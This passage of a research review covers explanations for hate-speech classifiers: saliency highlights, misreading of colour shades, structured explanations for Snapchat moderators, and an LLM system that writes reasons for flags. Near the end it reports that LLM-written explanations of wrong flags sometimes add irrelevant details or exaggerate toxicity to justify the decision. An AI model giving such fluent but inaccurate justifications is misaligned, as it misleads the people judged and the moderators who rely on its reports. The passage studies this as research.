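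Highlights may also make the work less distressing. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (*Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, 2023) showed 283 crowdworkers 12 tweets that a classifier had flagged as hateful, half of them wrongly. One group saw no explanation, one saw LIME highlights, and one saw a slightly changed version of the tweet that the classifier would not have flagged. Participants rated six negative feelings before and after the task. Their total rating rose by 3.4 points without explanations and by 1.7 with highlights. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.033), but it was one of many comparisons, so it needs confirmation.

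Highlights did not significantly improve accuracy over no explanation. The paper reports that highlights led to higher accuracy than the changed tweets, but the printed averages of 0.476 and 0.465 are too close for the effect size it gives. With the changed tweets, discomfort rose by 4.1 points among Asian participants, whom the hateful tweets targeted, and by 1.7 points among the others.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that highlights reduced discomfort because people could look at the worst words without reading the whole sentence. If so, highlights may spare moderators some distress for the same reason they cause moderators to miss toxicity.

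### Misreading a highlight

Readers can misunderstand even a faithful highlight. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short review sentences each, with the words in stronger or weaker shades of red. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. The researchers assigned the shades at random to separate the effect of the colour from the effects of the word itself. They then fitted a statistical model to the 7,500 ratings, estimating a curve for each possible influence and allowing for differences in how individuals used the scale.

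The shade had by far the largest effect, as it should. But for the same shade, ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. The researchers suggest that longer words look more important because they have a larger coloured area. Ratings were also higher for strongly positive or negative words, which suggests that people confused a word's importance to the model with its importance to them. One participant gave a red full stop a 3, unsure why it would be important.

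The effect of word length appeared again in a study with 25 German speakers and in another with 60 people who saw real integrated gradients scores. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced it with SHAP scores on sentences from Wikipedia. The effect of positive and negative words is less certain, because it was not significant in the integrated gradients study and was not tested in the German one.

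If a highlight gave "gay" and "idiot" the same colour, readers would probably underestimate the importance of "gay" because it is shorter and less negative. They need to notice that word if the classifier relies on a shortcut.

Schuff and colleagues also tried bar charts, in which every word's bar has the same width. This removed the effect of word length, but most of the other distortions remained. Adjusting the colours to offset the expected misreadings stopped ratings from drifting upwards over the session but created a different word-length bias.

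### What a reader cannot tell from a highlight

Suppose a moderator sees the comment "My gay neighbour called me an idiot" labelled "toxic", with "idiot" highlighted. The toy classifier, which uses both "gay" and "idiot", would flag this comment, and so would a repaired version that ignores "gay". The highlight is complete for the repaired version but omits the original's use of "gay" as a shortcut. The moderator sees the same thing in both cases, so they can't tell by reading whether the highlight is faithful. They could tell by removing "gay" from the comment and running the classifier again, because the probability would fall only for the original.

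The decision is also wrong, because the writer is the one being insulted. A busy moderator who sees "idiot" highlighted has an apparent reason to accept the decision, but might have looked again if "gay" had been highlighted. A plausible highlight could therefore increase trust in a wrong decision.

Researchers could measure this effect by showing people the same wrong decisions with plausible and with faithful highlights, and counting how many they accept with each. None of the moderation experiments described here did this. The closest is the small study by Pruthi and colleagues, in which three students no longer suspected gender bias once they saw misleading attention highlights.

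Some evidence suggests that explanations can earn trust whether or not the decision is right. In *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, a master's thesis at LUT University, Aziz (2026) asked eight people to rate 100 hate speech classifications. Each appeared in four forms: BERT's label alone, an explanation written by GPT, a GPT explanation based on BERT's label, and one that also used SHAP scores. When the classification was wrong, average trust was 96–98% of what it was when the classification was right. This is small-scale evidence, since all 9,600 ratings came from the same eight people, and they rated written explanations, not highlights.

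In the thesis, people's faithfulness ratings also had almost no correlation with how well the explanations agreed with the words that annotators had marked in HateXplain. Aziz called this agreement "ground-truth faithfulness" and concluded that people could not distinguish faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. But agreement with annotators measures plausibility, so the result cannot show whether people recognised which words BERT had used.

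A category label may increase trust too. *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025) reports interviews about filters for hate against disabled people. One participant said that a specific category made them trust the AI more than the general label "ableism" did, and that they would be less likely to check the original comment. Trusting the filter can spare people from reading abuse, but it also makes them less likely to notice the filter's mistakes.

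### Explanations that refer to a rule

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested explanations with 25 professional moderators from Snapchat. Each moderator judged 800 posts without an explanation, 800 with the text of the rule that the post supposedly broke, and 800 with a structured explanation. A structured explanation marks parts of the post and labels each with its role in the rule. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, it marks "immigrants" as the target and the protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

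These marks look like highlights, but they explain why a post breaks a rule rather than what a classifier used, so they are not attributions. Human annotators made them, so there was no classifier for them to be faithful to. They can also express relations that attributions leave out, such as the neighbour being the target of the insult in "My gay neighbour is an idiot".

| Result | Text of the rule | Structured explanation |
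|---|---|---|
| Average change in time per post | no significant change | 1.34 seconds faster |
| Moderators who became faster | 5 | 9 |
| Moderators with no significant change | 13 | 13 |
| Moderators who became slower | 7 | 3 |
| Moderators who used it consistently, by their own account | 2 | 15 |

Moderators took 18.14 seconds per post on average, and structured explanations saved 7.4% of that time, or about 18 minutes over 800 posts. All three moderators who became slower had started with the structured explanations, before they were used to the posts. Accuracy did not change significantly. In the survey afterwards, 21 of the 25 moderators preferred the structured explanations.

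The experiment also tested whether wrong explanations mislead professional moderators. In each set of 800 posts, 80 broke no rule but came with structured explanations that the researchers had altered to suggest a violation. These explanations did not significantly change the moderators' accuracy on those posts. Crowdworkers may be easier to persuade. Calabrese and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Han Wang and others in which wrong explanations could convince crowdworkers to change their minds about whether a post was hateful.

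Good explanations could save moderators this much time, but current systems don't produce explanations as accurate as those in the experiment. There, 80% of the explanations were correct, while the best model that Calabrese and colleagues knew of for producing structured explanations had an F1 score of only 53%. Even at 80%, some moderators criticised the explanations as inaccurate and stressed that they still needed to read the whole post.

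Written explanations may help more than highlights with subtle abuse, which may contain no obvious word to highlight. In *BiasX* (2023), more than 450 participants judged posts of varying difficulty, some with a short explanation of the social bias that the post implied. The explanations helped them identify subtly toxic posts more accurately. Carton and colleagues' experiment found no improvement in accuracy, but the two studies used different posts and tasks, so the format of the explanations may not be the only reason for the different results.

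### Reasons for the author of a removed post

People whose posts are removed cannot tell from a highlight which rule they broke. If a platform removes "I am a gay teacher" and highlights "gay", the teacher can see which word the classifier reacted to but not what the platform objects to.

Some papers cite legal duties to explain AI decisions. Nguyen and colleagues write that some jurisdictions have started to require explanations when AI advises people on certain decisions. They quote a draft of Article 13(1) of the EU's AI Act, from before the Act was adopted, which required high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable users to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately".

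This wording does not require anyone to show which input words affected the output. It would apply to a toxicity classifier only if the classifier counted as high-risk, and it concerns people who use the system's output, such as moderators, more than the people whose posts they judge. Highlights could make the output easier to interpret, but so could information about typical errors or about what the probability means.

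Nguyen and colleagues also quote the US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of nonbinding recommendations. It is closer to what the teacher needs because it calls for explanations that are "technically valid, meaningful and useful" to the person affected and to the system's operators. "Technically valid" suggests faithfulness, and "meaningful" suggests that the reader has to understand the explanation, but the passage does not specify a method. Neither text supports the claim that the law requires explanations based on the input words.

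### Explaining a flag in words

Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026), in *Explain the Flag*, propose written explanations as an alternative to removing posts without giving a reason. Their system covers English, French and Greek and makes two checks.

The first check searches the post for derogatory terms listed in a vocabulary compiled from Wiktionary. The vocabulary has 3,904 English, 1,644 French and 288 Greek entries, each describing a term's offensive and harmless meanings. The Greek word αδερφή, for example, can mean "sister" or "nun" but is also a slur for a gay man. If the post contains a listed term, a language model reads the post and the entry, decides which meaning applies and writes an explanation. In the second check, a language model looks for attacks on people because of their identity, whether or not the post contains a listed term. The system flags the post if either check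 finds hate speech. If both do, a language model merges the two explanations.

To evaluate the system, 18 people from organisations that work on hate speech and online safety labelled 1,600 tweets, with three people labelling each tweet. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how well the explanations captured why a text was hate speech. The researchers tried the system with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and with smaller models based on Llama.

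| Language and model | F1, second check alone | F1, both checks | Rating of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Claude | 0.84 | 0.90 | 4.24 |
| English, Llama-based | 0.82 | 0.82 | 3.92 |
| French, Claude | 0.91 | 0.93 | 4.45 |
| French, Llama-based | 0.67 | 0.81 | 4.40 |
| Greek, Claude | 0.81 | 0.83 | 3.35 |
| Greek, Llama-based | 0.80 | 0.84 | 3.19 |

The vocabulary improved detection in five of the six comparisons. Whether it also improved the explanations is unknown, because nobody rated explanations from the second check alone. The raters were the people who had labelled the tweets, and they already knew a lot about hate speech. The study did not include people whose posts had been removed, so it does not show whether such explanations help them understand or contest a decision.

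An author can at least dispute this kind of explanation. If the system flags αδερφή as a slur, the author can reply that the post was about a sister, and a moderator can check that against the post without knowing how the system works.

The explanation may still not be faithful. The system can record which vocabulary entry matched and which check flagged the post, and both are facts about how it reached its decision. The written text is less reliable evidence because, in both checks, the language model outputs its decision before the explanation. The text may therefore justify the decision without having played any part in it. When the system merges two explanations, the model that writes the final version receives only those explanations, not the post.

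Wrong flags also come with explanations. When the system used Claude, a quarter of the Greek tweets it flagged were not hate speech according to the majority of annotators. Liartis and colleagues found that explanations of these mistakes got lower ratings for content but were still acceptably fluent. Some added irrelevant details to justify the decision or exaggerated how toxic the text was. Someone who had written nothing hateful could therefore receive a fluent explanation of why their post was hate speech.
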